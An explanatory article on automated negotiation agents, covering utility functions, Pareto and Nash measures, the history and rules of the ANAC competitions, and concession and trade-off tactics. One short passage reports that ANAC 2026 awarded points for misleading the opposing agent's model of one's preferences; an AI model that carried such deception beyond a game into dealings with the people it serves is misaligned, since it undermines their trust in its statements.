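# Automated negotiation agents, from the ANAC competitions to learned dialogue negotiators

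## What is an automated negotiator, and what counts as a good result?

Automated negotiation is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that bargain. Such a program, called an agent, negotiates for itself or for a user, and the other side may be another program or a person. Jennings, Parsons and colleagues, in *Automated Negotiation*, define negotiation as communication by which a group of agents try to reach an agreement acceptable to all of them. Agents may negotiate the price of a camera, the terms of a job, or how much electricity a large consumer will forgo at peak hours. Researchers have worked on such programs since the 1980s, and since 2010 they have entered them in a yearly tournament, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). Most of these agents exchange structured offers instead of using language, and the hard part is choosing which offer to make next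 and when to accept the other side's.

### The parts of a negotiation

Two parties negotiate over a fixed list of issues, each with several possible values, and an offer proposes one value for every issue. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes a buyer and a seller who must agree on a laptop's brand, hard disk size and monitor size. Each issue has three options, so there are 27 possible deals. The number grows fast as issues and values are added. Another problem from the same tournament has eight issues with five values each, which makes 390,625 possible deals.

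Each side's preferences take the form of a utility function, which turns any offer into a number, usually from 0 to 1. The simplest kind, and the one ANAC used in 2011, is linear and additive. Every issue has a weight *w*, the weights add up to 1, and every value of an issue has a score *v* between 0 and 1. The utility of an offer is the weighted sum:

U(offer) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

This form cannot express preferences about one issue that depend on another. For example, a candidate cannot use it to express that they need a high salary only if the job means commuting every day. The issues, their values and the two utility functions together make up a domain.

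Each side also has a reservation value, the utility it gets if there is no deal. For a candidate this might be the value of another job offer, and for an employer that of the next applicant. An agent that serves its user well rejects any deal worth less than the user's reservation value. In the 2011 tournament, both sides got zero utility if they failed to reach a deal.

The parties are also under time pressure, because a deadline ends the negotiation and a discount factor *d* can make a late deal worth less than an early one. If *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, a deal with utility U is worth U × dᵗ at time *t*. When *d* = 1, delay does not reduce a deal's value. In the domains of the 2011 final, *d* ranged from 0.424 to 1. Baarslag and colleagues point out that without a deadline or a discount, a negotiation might go on forever, and an agent could try a great many offers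 just to find out what the other side likes. They measured time in seconds instead of rounds, so an agent could not tell in advance how many offers it would get to make, because that depended partly on how long its opponent took to compute a reply.

In the alternating offers protocol, one party makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. They take turns until one accepts or leaves, or time runs out. The parties exchange nothing else, so their offers are also the only evidence each has of the other's preferences.

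### A job with two issues

Take a candidate and an employer who have to settle a salary *s* and a number of remote working days *r*. Each can be 0, 0.5 or 1: a low, middle or high salary, and no, half or full remote work. The candidate cares somewhat more about working from home, and the employer cares mostly about money:

- candidate's utility = 0.4s + 0.6r
- employer's utility = 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3(1 − r)

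Both sides have a reservation value of 0.3. There are only nine possible deals, so we can list them all. A side's gain is its utility minus its reservation value, and a dash marks a deal that one side would refuse because it does better with no deal.

| Salary | Remote work | Candidate | Employer | Sum | Product of gains | Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | none | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – | yes |
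| low | half | 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0 | yes |
| low | full | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.30 | 0.12 | yes |
| middle | none | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.85 | – | no |
| middle | half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.04 | no |
| middle | full | 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 0.025 | yes |
| high | none | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | no |
| high | half | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.85 | – | no |
| high | full | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | – | yes |

Meeting halfway on both issues gives each side 0.5. A low salary with full remote work gives the candidate 0.6 and the employer 0.7. Both do better because each gives way on the issue that matters less to it. Much of the research on negotiating agents is about finding such trades without seeing the table of both sides' scores.

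Time pressure can reverse the comparison. With a discount factor of 0.5, the better deal is worth only about 0.42 to the candidate and 0.49 to the employer if they reach it halfway to the deadline, which is less than each would have got by splitting everything in the first second.

### Measuring a deal

A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other possible deal is better for one side without being worse for the other. The even split is not Pareto-efficient, because both sides do better with the trade. Five of the nine deals are efficient, and together they form the Pareto frontier. Efficiency is a weak requirement, since a low salary with no remote work meets it even though the candidate gets nothing from that deal and would reject it.

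Social welfare is the sum of the two utilities. It is highest, at 1.3, for the low salary with full remote work. The sum is easy to compute, but it depends on the scale of each side's numbers. Multiplying the candidate's utilities and reservation value by five doesn't change the candidate's preferences, but it makes the sum largest for a high salary with full remote work, a deal the employer would refuse.

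The Nash point, the deal with the largest product of gains, avoids that problem. Here it is again the low salary with full remote work, where the product is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Multiplying one side's numbers by five multiplies every product by five, so the same deal still has the largest product. The product is also zero when either side gains nothing, which favours deals where both sides gain.

Researchers often report how far a deal lies from these landmarks. They plot the deal as a point, with one side's utility on each axis, and measure the straight-line distance. The even split at (0.5, 0.5) lies 0.22 from the Nash point at (0.6, 0.7), which is also the nearest point on the Pareto frontier. A middle salary with full remote work lies on the frontier, so its Pareto distance is zero, but it is 0.40 from the Nash point and leaves the employer barely above its reservation value.

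In the job example, the same deal has the highest sum and the highest product, but a deal can have both and still be unfair. The Nice or Die domain from the 2011 final has only three possible deals. One gives each side 0.3, and each of the other two gives one side 1 and the other 0.16. All three are Pareto-efficient. The equal deal has a sum of 0.6 and a product of 0.09, against 1.16 and 0.16 for the lopsided deals, so only someone who values equality for its own sake would prefer it. Two agents that could toss a coin to choose between the lopsided deals would expect 0.58 each, nearly double what the equal deal gives them, but the alternating offers protocol doesn't allow this. They also couldn't take turns over several meetings, because Baarslag and colleagues stopped agents from carrying anything over from one negotiation to the next.

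### Why private preferences make the problem hard

A computer given both utility functions can immediately find the Nash point of the job example, but each agent has only its own function. *GENIUS* (Lin, Kraus and colleagues, 2012), which describes the simulation platform behind ANAC, assumes that both sides have the full list of possible deals but that each side's preferences are private. The researcher can see the Pareto frontier, but the agents have no access to it. In the 2011 tournament, an agent was not even given its opponent's ranking of the values within any single issue.

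Suppose the candidate's agent faces a different employer with the weights reversed: 0.3 on salary and 0.7 on having staff in the office. A low salary with full remote work now gives the employer 0.3, the same as no deal. The even split still gives each side 0.5, but now no other deal is better for both. This makes the even split efficient with this employer, although it was wasteful with the first, and the agent can't tell from the candidate's utility function which employer it faces.

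An agent that doesn't know its opponent's preferences can also make a concession that leaves the opponent worse off. Suppose a job candidate's agent moves from middle salary and full remote work to high salary and half remote work. It gives up 0.1 of its own utility and appears, from its side, to be moving towards the employer, but with the original weights the employer's utility drops from 0.35 to 0.15. Lin and colleagues call a step "unfortunate" when the proposer means it as a concession but the new offer is worse for the other side than the last. An agent can also assume a conflict where there is none. In a 2011 domain about a company takeover, both firms wanted the buyer to hire the acquired company's founders, but an agent that assumed opposing preferences on every issue would have seen hiring them as a sacrifice.

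Asking the other side for its utility function does not solve this, because each side has a reason to keep quiet or mislead. If the employer learned that the candidate would settle for anything worth 0.3, it could hold out for a low salary with half remote work, which would give the employer 0.85 and the candidate no gain. Yet both lose if neither finds the good trade.

### Ranking agents

An agent can also be judged on its record over many negotiations. For example, three agents might each bargain for the candidate with many employers, with the original weights in every negotiation. The holdout insists on a middle salary with full remote work and gets it 70% of the time. The trader proposes a low salary with full remote work and gets it 90% of the time. The splitter always gets its even split. When talks fail, both sides receive 0.3.

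| Agent | Agreement rate | Candidate's average utility | Average sum for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 70% | 0.65 | 0.985 |
| Trader | 90% | 0.57 | 1.23 |
| Splitter | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The percentages are invented, but they show how the best agent can differ depending on the measure. A user who wants the best terms for herself should choose the holdout. Someone running a marketplace would prefer traders, and a firm that only counts signed contracts would choose the splitter. The agreement rate is the easiest of these figures to misread, because an agent can reach 100% by accepting everything and sometimes no deal is the right result. For example, if both reservation values were 0.75, none of the nine deals would satisfy both sides.

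Real agents diverge in the same way. HardHeaded, a program from TU Delft, won the 2011 final with an average utility of 0.749, and IAMhaggler2011, from Southampton, came third with 0.686. The tournament never paired an agent with a copy of itself. When Baarslag and colleagues ran those pairings separately, two copies of HardHeaded averaged 0.576 each, the lowest of the eight finalists, while two copies of IAMhaggler2011 averaged 0.776, the highest. If everyone had used the tournament's winner, everyone would have done worse than with any other finalist. (These averages count a failed negotiation as zero, so they mix poor deals with missed ones.)

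In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, revising a set of agents produced a statistically significant rise in agreement rate but not in score. Fourteen graduate students wrote agents for a larger version of the job problem, with five issues and 1,296 possible deals. Half of them then received logs of their agents' past negotiations, and the students revised their programs. Some learned from the logs that talks had broken down because their agents were too strict. After the revision, the share of negotiations that ended in a full agreement rose from 77.3% to 85%. Average utility rose from 363 to 384 for the employer and from 337 to 366 for the candidate (this domain did not use the 0-to-1 scale), but neither rise was statistically significant. With so few agents, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real gain in score.

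*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) reports that ANAC gives separate prizes for individual utility and for joint utility. The organisers have not tried to settle on one measure of a good result.

### Where the field came from

Negotiation research has its earliest roots in game theory. *NegMAS*, by Mohammad, Nakadai and Greenwald, traces it to John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, the source of the Nash point, and to Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 analysis of alternating offers. Rubinstein assumed perfect information, in which neither side has anything to learn about the other. That assumption gives precise results, but it removes most of what makes the job example difficult for a program.

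In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence studied negotiation as one way for several programs to divide the work of solving a problem together. Kraus, in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, cites Conry and colleagues, who proposed negotiation in several stages for problems with many interlocking constraints and no central planner. Moehlman and Lesser used negotiation for distributed planning, in which each agent searched for a plan that met its own important constraints.

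Those programs were on the same team. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, considers agents that different designers build for different ends. Such agents share information or do favours only when it serves their own goals. A designer who controls the whole system can impose good behaviour on every program in it, but nobody can do that when rival firms build the agents. The remaining option is to choose rules under which self-interested agents behave well.

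They illustrate this with a telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers and picks the cheapest. Suppose one carrier can profitably take the call at 18 cents a minute and the next at 20. If the winner receives the price it bid, the cheaper carrier has a reason to guess its rival's price and ask for more than 18. If it guesses 21, it loses a call that it could have carried at the lowest cost. If the winner instead receives the second-lowest bid, a carrier's own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so the cheaper carrier does best to bid 18 and has no reason to guess.

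This example is an auction, and no remedy as simple exists for two parties haggling over several issues. The approach still changed the field. Rosenschein and Zlotkin developed it in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994), where they also worked out when an agent gains by lying. In 2026 IFAAMAS, the foundation behind the main conference on autonomous agents, gave the book its Influential Paper Award and noted that much earlier work had assumed fully collaborative agents with a common goal.

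Lopes, Wooldridge and Novais (2009), in *Negotiation among autonomous computational agents*, link the growing importance of negotiating software to electronic commerce, supply chains run by agents, and virtual enterprises. A program that buys parts from strangers cannot assume it will know their preferences, or even be able to estimate them well. Yet many agents in the literature relied on such knowledge, as Baarslag and colleagues complained, and their designers often tested them only against simple opponents. Each group also used its own experimental setting, which made it hard to compare agents from different groups.

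## How does the yearly competition test negotiating agents?

In ANAC, agents from many research groups negotiate using the same platform, domains and rules. Each agent faces many opponents, and the agent with the highest average utility wins. The organisers have changed the task almost every year since 2010, usually by dropping an assumption that made it easier than real bargaining.

### Genius

Lin and colleagues built the platform, Genius, so that a researcher could write a negotiation strategy without also writing the software around it. The programmer supplies one method that receives the other side's offer and another that returns the agent's next move. Genius passes the messages, enforces the protocol and keeps time. The version they described in 2012 came with seven domains, the largest with more than seven million possible deals, and six ready-made strategies to practise against.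 It could run a single negotiation or a tournament, and a person could take one side. Its analysis tools plot every possible deal, mark the Pareto frontier and the Nash point, and trace both sides' offers, so a designer can see where an intended concession went wrong.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether these tools helped people write better agents. In one experiment, 51 undergraduates wrote agents with only the job-candidate domain as an example. They then received the analysis tools and had several days to revise. The agents' average utility rose from 517 to 525 as employer and from 490 to 505 as candidate. Both rises were statistically significant, but they were only about 2% and 3% of the range of possible scores. The revised agents also did badly in a domain the students had never seen, a negotiation between Britain and Zimbabwe over a tobacco treaty. Only 32.3% of those talks ended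 in a full agreement, compared with 64.4% in the familiar domain.

In the experiment with 14 graduate students, everyone received the tobacco domain as a second example before revising their agents, and half also received logs of past negotiations. The rate of full agreements in the tobacco domain rose from 39.2% to 50.5%. A third domain, a class project with 15,625 possible deals, was a better test because the students never saw it. The rate there rose from 66.5% to 76.8%, which suggests that a second example made the agents more general. But no group revised its agents without new material, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt. The revised agents also negotiated only with each other, and an agent can do better just because its opponents have become less strict.

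### How a tournament runs

The basic format is a round robin. In 2011, each of 18 teams submitted an agent and a domain with utility functions for both sides. Every agent negotiated with each of the other 17 twice in every domain, swapping sides because one role can be easier than the other. In the job example, each agent would bargain once as the candidate and once as the employer. The full set was 153 pairs × 2 roles × 18 domains, or 5,508 negotiations. Baarslag and colleagues ran it three times to reduce the effect of chance. With a limit of three minutes per negotiation, the three runs could take up to 826 hours of computing, which they spread over five machines.

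The eight agents with the best averages went through to the final. Their teams had two weeks to improve them and could study the detailed results and all the domains from the qualifying round. The teams then had to submit new domains for the final, so tuning an agent to the old ones would not have helped.

Both agents know the discount factor, but neither knows the other's preferences or strategy. In 2011, the organisers started a fresh copy of each agent for every negotiation, and the rules forbade agents to save data to disk or use the internet, so an agent had only the three minutes of the negotiation to learn about its opponent. The rules also forbade agents that recognise a domain and look up the opponent's utility function. ANAC also bans agents designed to benefit another particular agent. Without that rule, a university with two entries could make one concede everything to the other.

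An agent's score is its average utility over all its negotiations, while the prize for joint utility depends on the average sum of both sides' utilities.

### What the average rewards

This design is good at testing whether a strategy works in many settings. Baarslag and colleagues reviewed the first six years and concluded that no strategy beats all others in every negotiation. Which one does best depends on the size of the domain, the opponent's strategy and how far the two sides' interests conflict. Averaging over many domains favours agents that rarely do badly. Agent K won in 2010 after coming first in only one of the three domains and second in the other two.

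The average also gives a weak opponent as much weight as a strong one. Suppose an agent in an eight-agent final has seven opponents, some of which yield easily while the others are tough. The exploiter in the table below gets very good deals from yielding opponents and poor ones from tough opponents. The all-rounder's results vary less. (The numbers are invented.)

| Agent | Utility against a yielding opponent | Utility against a tough opponent | Average with 4 yielding, 3 tough | Average with 2 yielding, 5 tough |
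|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| All-rounder | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The winner changes between the last two columns even though both agents stay the same. This also happens with real entries. Baarslag and colleagues found that some strategies in the 2011 competition did well only when there were weaker opponents to exploit. A qualifying round removes many weak agents before the final, but it does not solve the problem, because agents qualify by scoring well against a field that still includes the weak ones.

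In *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues had the five best agents from the 2014 competition negotiate again in 108 new scenarios. DoNA, which had come second in the tournament, did worse than the other four. The rerun can't show whether the new opponents or the new scenarios caused the drop, but it shows that an agent's high rank may not hold when both change.

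The 2011 rules left out reputation as well. An agent that starts afresh each time faces no consequences for having treated the same opponent harshly before, whereas a firm that buys from the same suppliers every month might. Because the deadline is in seconds, a slow program exchanges fewer offers, so the score depends partly on how efficiently the team wrote its code.

### How the task changed

In the first competition, in 2010, each agent had its own three minutes, and nearly every negotiation used all the time. The organisers responded in 2011 with a shared three-minute clock and discount factors, which gave agents a reason to settle early. In 2012 they added private reservation values, and in 2013 they let agents learn from earlier sessions. All four competitions used two-party negotiations with linear utility functions. According to ANAC, agents for these domains improved a great deal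 at first, but the gains began to shrink within a few years.

The 2014 task was much harder. Its utility functions were non-linear, so an agent could not find its own best deal by picking the best value for each issue, as it can with a linear function. Each function consisted of overlapping boxes in the space of possible offers. Each box was worth some number of points, and an offer's utility was the total for all the boxes it fell into. For example, a box could cover every offer that combines a high salary with no remote work, so the value of a high salary would depend on whether the job allowed remote work. An agent could not inspect even its own function and could only query it with one offer at a time to get that offer's utility.

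The largest of these domains had 50 issues with ten values each, which makes 10⁵⁰ possible deals. An agent could check only a tiny fraction of them in three minutes, so it had to search for deals that suited its own side as well as for ones the opponent might accept. Aydoğan and colleagues calculated that a full round robin among the 19 working agents would take at least 1,026 hours, so the organisers divided them into three pools to finish in time. As a result, an agent's chance of reaching the final depended partly on its pool.

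From 2015 to 2018, negotiations in the main league involved more than two parties. They used the stacked alternating offers protocol, which extends turn-taking to larger groups. In 2019 and 2020, an agent started with only partial information about its user's preferences and had to get more while it negotiated. The organisers reasoned that people often don't fully know what they want when they start negotiating. The league returned to two-party negotiations in 2021 and 2022, but agents could now learn from each encounter during the tournament.

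*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which one agent negotiates with several others in turn, and the value of each deal depends on the rest. In one scenario, a job hunter negotiates salary and office days with a series of employers, and its final utility is that of the best deal it gets. In another, a buyer wants a total of ten units from several sellers, and its utility falls if it ends up with more or fewer. The buyer must decide whether to take six units now without knowing what the next seller will offer. The number of possible combinations of deals also grows very quickly with the number of negotiations, and the entrants' biggest difficulty was running out of memory. In the job example, each negotiation can end in one of nine deals or no deal, so five employers give 100,000 combinations.

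In 2026, ANAC scored agents on deception as well as on the utility they got from the deal. The two agents in a negotiation split an extra point according to which better misled the other's opponent model, which is an agent's estimate of what the other side wants.

### People, Diplomacy and supply chains

Since 2017, ANAC has run several leagues side by side. From 2017 to 2019, one of them used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to conquer half of its supply centres. The value of an agreement depends on the state of the board, so an agent has to estimate that value instead of getting it from a utility function.

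The human-agent league, which also began in 2017, paired agents with people. The agents could make partial offers, state preferences and display emotions, and the people filled in a survey afterwards. One prize went to the agent that people liked best and were most willing to use again, which can't be measured in the agents-only league. The league first ran until 2022. The organisers held a pilot in 2025, in which conference participants conducted 1,456 negotiations, and brought the league back in 2026 with text messages alongside the offers.

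The supply-chain league started in 2019 and required new software. Mohammad and colleagues point out that Genius fixes the issues and utility functions for a whole negotiation and provides little support for negotiations that affect one another. A factory's utility function can change during a negotiation, because the value of a steel delivery depends on how many parts the factory has sold. The factory may also be negotiating with suppliers and customers at the same time, and those negotiations affect one another.

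NegMAS is a Python platform that places agents in a simulated world, where they decide when to negotiate, with whom and about what. A "controller" can coordinate several negotiations for the same agent, and the agent's utility function can change as other deals go through. NegMAS can also run most Genius agents, though these assume fixed utilities and so don't work in every simulation. According to NegMAS's *Basics*, the platform includes scenarios from the 2010–2018 competitions. By 2025, the main league was using NegMAS too.

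In the supply-chain league, each agent runs a factory that buys materials and sells products, and tries to make the most profit. Non-negotiable contracts bring raw materials in at one end of the chain and take finished products out at the other. In between, the agents negotiate prices and quantities each simulated day, and a factory that doesn't meet its obligations pays a penalty. Suppose a factory needs ten units and has three possible suppliers. It could end up with thirty if it asks each of them for ten, but if it splits the order and two suppliers refuse, it will have too few.

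The 2025 league had two tracks. In the OneShot track, products perish overnight and an agent negotiates as either a buyer or a seller, so one day's profit affects the next day's only through how partners behave afterwards. In the Standard track, factories can store products at a cost and negotiate delivery dates, and they must buy and sell at the same time.

The organisers publish the agents' code, so newcomers can build on earlier entries and compete against them. Aydoğan and colleagues report that from 2020 every finalist in the supply-chain league could beat the previous year's winner. This pattern weakened in 2025, when the 2024 OneShot winner was still the top performer in its track. Comparing agents across years gives better evidence of progress than a yearly ranking, which only compares agents entered in the same year.

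The competition grew from 7 teams in 2010 to 24 in 2015 and 42 in 2025. Its first 16 editions drew more than 850 participants in total.

ANAC (2026) plans to hold the 18th edition in Kyoto in August 2027, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It expects to keep the main, supply-chain and human-agent leagues and add a fourth, called Hybrid Intelligence, in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team against a third party. The score will depend on what the two achieve together. As of October 2026, the detailed rules had not been released.

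## How fast should an agent concede?

An agent that lowers its demands slowly gets good terms from an opponent who gives way first, but may run out of time. An agent that lowers them quickly makes more deals, but on worse terms. Much of the later work on this choice starts from *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998). Faratin and his colleagues were building agents for British Telecom, whose departments had to agree with one another and with outside suppliers on the price, timing and quality of the work behind a customer's quote. These agents didn't know each other's preferences or deadlines, or whether a deal was possible, so they couldn't calculate the best offer in advance.

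Faratin and colleagues gave agents simple functions called tactics. Each tactic computes the next offer from a single input, which can be the time left, some other resource, or the opponent's behaviour. An agent can combine tactics. Suppose a seller's time tactic suggests a price of £38 and its imitation tactic suggests £34. If the seller weights the time tactic three times as heavily as the imitation tactic, it asks for £37. It can change the weights during the negotiation, for example by moving from a stubborn tactic to a yielding one as the deadline approaches.

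### Conceding by the clock

A time-dependent tactic ignores what the other side does. With time *t* again running from 0 to 1, the agent's target utility is:

u(t) = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin)(1 − F(t)), where F(t) = k + (1 − k)t^(1/e)

Pmax is the most the agent will demand, and Pmin is the least, usually its reservation value. The constant *k* is the share of the range between them that the agent gives up in its first offer. With Pmin = 0.3, Pmax = 1 and *k* = 0.2, for example, it opens at 0.86. The parameter *e* (β in the 1998 paper) sets the shape of the curve. The table shows the targets for *k* = 0.

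| Type of agent | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware (e = 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Linear (e = 1) | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Conceder (e = 5) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

An agent is Boulware if *e* is below 1 and a Conceder if *e* is above 1. Halfway through the available time, this Boulware agent has conceded very little, while the Conceder has made most of its total concession. The Boulware agent makes 41% of its total concession in the last tenth of the time, which leaves few offers for reaching a deal. Faratin and colleagues also describe an exponential curve that makes a Boulware agent wait even longer before conceding.

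Designers originally had to choose *e*, the parameter that shapes the concession curve, themselves. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a later algorithm that changes the curve depending on whether the opponent's concessions are speeding up, slowing down or steady, and other systems that learn *e* by reinforcement learning.

### Conceding by resources or by imitation

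A resource-dependent tactic makes the agent concede more as it runs low on a resource other than time. One version replaces F(t) with k + (1 − k)exp(−R), where R is the amount of the resource left. Suppose R is the number of suppliers a buyer is talking to, with k = 0 and the same range as before. The buyer demands 0.97 with three suppliers, 0.91 with two, and 0.74 with one. Another version moves the deadline later when the agent has more partners and earlier as its negotiations grow longer.

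Unlike time, a resource can increase again. If a third supplier joins, the buyer's target rises from 0.91 to 0.97, and the buyer takes back part of its concession. The freight paper describes a similar problem when market prices move during the talks. If the shape of the curve depends on the current price gap, an agent that has been raising its offers may suddenly make a lower one. The number of partners is also a crude measure, since one eager supplier may be more useful than three reluctant ones. In *Negotiating Concurrently with Unknown Opponents in Complex, Real-Time Domains*, Williams, Robu and colleagues treat talks with several opponents as a joint optimisation problem, using what the agent learns about each opponent's strategy during the talks.

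An agent can also copy its opponent, which protects it against one that never gives way. Faratin and colleagues define three forms of this tit-for-tat:

- **Relative tit-for-tat** copies the percentage change. If a seller drops from £100 to £90, a buyer at £50 multiplies its offer by 100/90 and bids £55.56. The weakness is that equal percentages are not equal amounts. The buyer has given £5.56 in return for £10, and a seller who follows the same rule gives up more than it gets.
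- **Absolute tit-for-tat** copies the amount, so the buyer would go up by £10. The same £10 may matter much more to one side than to the other. Faratin and colleagues add a small random change so that the two sides don't get stuck, but this can also make an agent give more than it received.
- **Averaged tit-for-tat** looks at several past offers, which smooths out sudden moves but makes the agent slow to notice a change. The published formula also compares the latest offer with one several steps earlier, so the same concession can count more than once. With a window of two, a buyer would answer the seller's single drop to £90 by raising its bid twice, to £55.56 and then £61.73.

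All three need earlier offers from the opponent to copy, so an agent must use another rule for its first offers. Two imitators can also deadlock if each waits for the other to concede.

With several issues, an agent can measure concessions in utility instead. In *Negotiating over Bundles and Prices Using Aggregate Knowledge*, a customer gives back a fixed fraction of any improvement in the shop's offer. But the customer can only measure the improvement by its own preferences. An employer playing tit-for-tat would see nothing to reward in the job candidate's misjudged concession from the first section, which left the employer worse off. (A later strategy called MiCRO avoids this by counting the other side's new offers instead of valuing them.)

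### Which tactic did best in 1998?

Faratin and colleagues tested nine groups of tactics against one another. Three were time-dependent (Boulware, linear and Conceder), three conceded according to how many offers the two sides had exchanged, and three were forms of tit-for-tat. A client and a server negotiated over price alone, and their acceptable ranges always overlapped. The researchers ran two hundred random settings with long deadlines and two hundred with short ones. A failed negotiation scored zero.

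When there was plenty of time, linear agents and those that behaved like them did best, closely followed by the imitators. The researchers had expected Boulware agents to do best, but these made too few deals, although they got high utility from the ones they made. When each message carried a charge, Boulware agents fell behind even the Conceders. With short deadlines, most tactics made far fewer deals. Conceders were less affected and overtook the Boulware agents, but linear agents still came first. Agents that counted offers instead of time did not adjust to the new deadline, and those that conceded slowly did badly. The imitators never beat the best tactic, but they ranked about third or fourth with either deadline.

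Servers that opened near their highest price got better deals on average than those that opened near their lowest. Boulware servers that opened high made fewer but better deals than those that opened low.

In early runs, clients also unexpectedly did better than servers, whichever tactic they used. Percentage-based tit-for-tat explained part of the gap, because servers' prices are higher and the same percentage concession is therefore a larger sum. Removing the tit-for-tat agents narrowed the gap, and it closed when the researchers also chose at random who went first. They then put the tit-for-tat agents back for the main tests.

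Linear agents succeeded on average against this mix of opponents, which had equal numbers of each family, but Faratin and colleagues predicted that a population of only Boulware agents would give different results. They tested only pure tactics, so the experiments don't show whether an agent gains by combining them.

### Choosing among offers of equal value

The 1998 tactics set the value of each issue separately, which can miss good trades. In the job example, a candidate conceding linearly on both issues would ask for a middle salary and half remote work halfway through the negotiation. This even split is inefficient with an employer who cares mostly about money. If the curve sets only the total utility, the agent can choose among all the offers that reach it. Suppose salary and remote work can take any value from 0 to 1 and the candidate's target is 0.6. The table shows three offers that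 meet this target and what each is worth to the two employers from the first section.

| Offer | Candidate | Employer who cares about money | Employer who wants staff in the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary 0, remote work 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Salary 0.75, remote work 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Salary 1, remote work 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The agent could pick one at random, or estimate the employer's preferences and pick the offer it expects the employer to like most. *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002) proposes the simpler rule of choosing the offer most similar to the opponent's last one. The opponent was willing to accept that offer, so it may also like a similar one.

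In the job example, similarity could be 1 minus the average difference across the two issues. Suppose the first employer has just proposed a salary of 0 and remote work of 0.5. The first row of the table is most similar to that proposal, at 0.75, and is also the best of the three for that employer. If the second employer has proposed a salary of 0.5 and no remote work, the second row is most similar, at 0.63. That row is worth 0.43 to the second employer, slightly less than the best of the three but much more than the 0.30 from the first row.

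In larger domains an agent can't compare every offer, so Faratin and colleagues use a method that searches for a good one. The search starts from the opponent's last offer and moves in small steps until it reaches the agent's target. At each step, the agent generates several random offers that are slightly better for itself than the last one chosen, and keeps the one most similar to the opponent's offer.

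In one example, a car dealer has offered a green car for £27,000 in ten weeks, and the customer has asked for a yellow one for £21,000 immediately. The dealer considers three replies that are each worth about 0.56 to it: a yellow car for £28,132 in five weeks, a red one for £26,568 in twelve, and a violet one for £28,506 in seven. Their similarity scores against the customer's request are 0.839, 0.828 and 0.751, so the dealer offers the yellow car.

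These scores depend on the weight given to each issue. The weights are supposed to reflect what matters to the customer, but the example uses the dealer's weights, with 0.8 on price. If price were weighted 0.9 and the other two issues 0.05 each, the red car would score highest. A customer who cares about little except price might also see the yellow car as a step backwards, because it costs £1,132 more than the green one.

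Faratin and colleagues tested such weights in negotiations over price, quality, time and a penalty. Knowing the order of the opponent's priorities worked about as well as knowing the exact weights. Wrong weights led to worse offers for the opponent than equal weights did, so an agent that knows nothing about the opponent's priorities should weight all issues equally. The search also had to be thorough. With only five random offers per step, the offer it found was often worse for the opponent than the agent's previous one.

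A second test compared agents that mixed trade-offs and concessions in different ways. The "smart" agent kept its own utility constant and looked for trades until the two sides stopped getting closer, then lowered its target by 0.05. Two smart agents reached the highest joint utility of any pair. A smart agent paired with one that alternated between trading and conceding reached a joint utility of 1.27, while two agents that chose between the two at random reached 0.99. But the two smart agents needed 19 rounds with a deadline of 20, so a slightly earlier deadline could have left them with nothing. Each result comes from a single case, not an average over many.

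*Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) notes that similarity-based rules usually work with any concession strategy. Trading by these rules therefore doesn't determine how fast an agent should lower its target.

### Planning a sequence of offers

Other researchers have tried to calculate the best concessions from what an agent believes about its opponent. In *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*, Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues consider someone selling a house who hopes for $300,000 but would take as little as $250,000. The seller believes that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between these two prices, and that the buyer will accept any price up to that limit.

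On a scale where 0 is $250,000 and 1 is $300,000, a price *x* is acceptable with probability 1 − x. If the seller has one offer left, its expected utility is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5, or $275,000. If there are more offers to come, a rejection still leaves the seller with the expected utility of those offers, U. The seller then maximises x(1 − x) + xU, and the best price is x = (1 + U)/2. That is $281,250 with two offers left, $288,754 with five, and $293,055 with ten.

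A seller with ten offers therefore starts at $293,055 and comes down slowly at first, then faster, much like a Boulware agent. But its final offer is $275,000, above its limit of $250,000. Selling at the limit would be worth no more than keeping the house, so the seller does better to ask for more and risk a rejection.

Baarslag and colleagues report that an agent using this rule got significantly more utility than existing strategies against opponents that included the top three agents from ANAC 2012. However, the rule doesn't account for what a rejection reveals about the buyer's limit, so the seller expects too much. With 100 offers, the seller expects a utility of 0.96, although the average buyer in this example would pay no more than 0.5.

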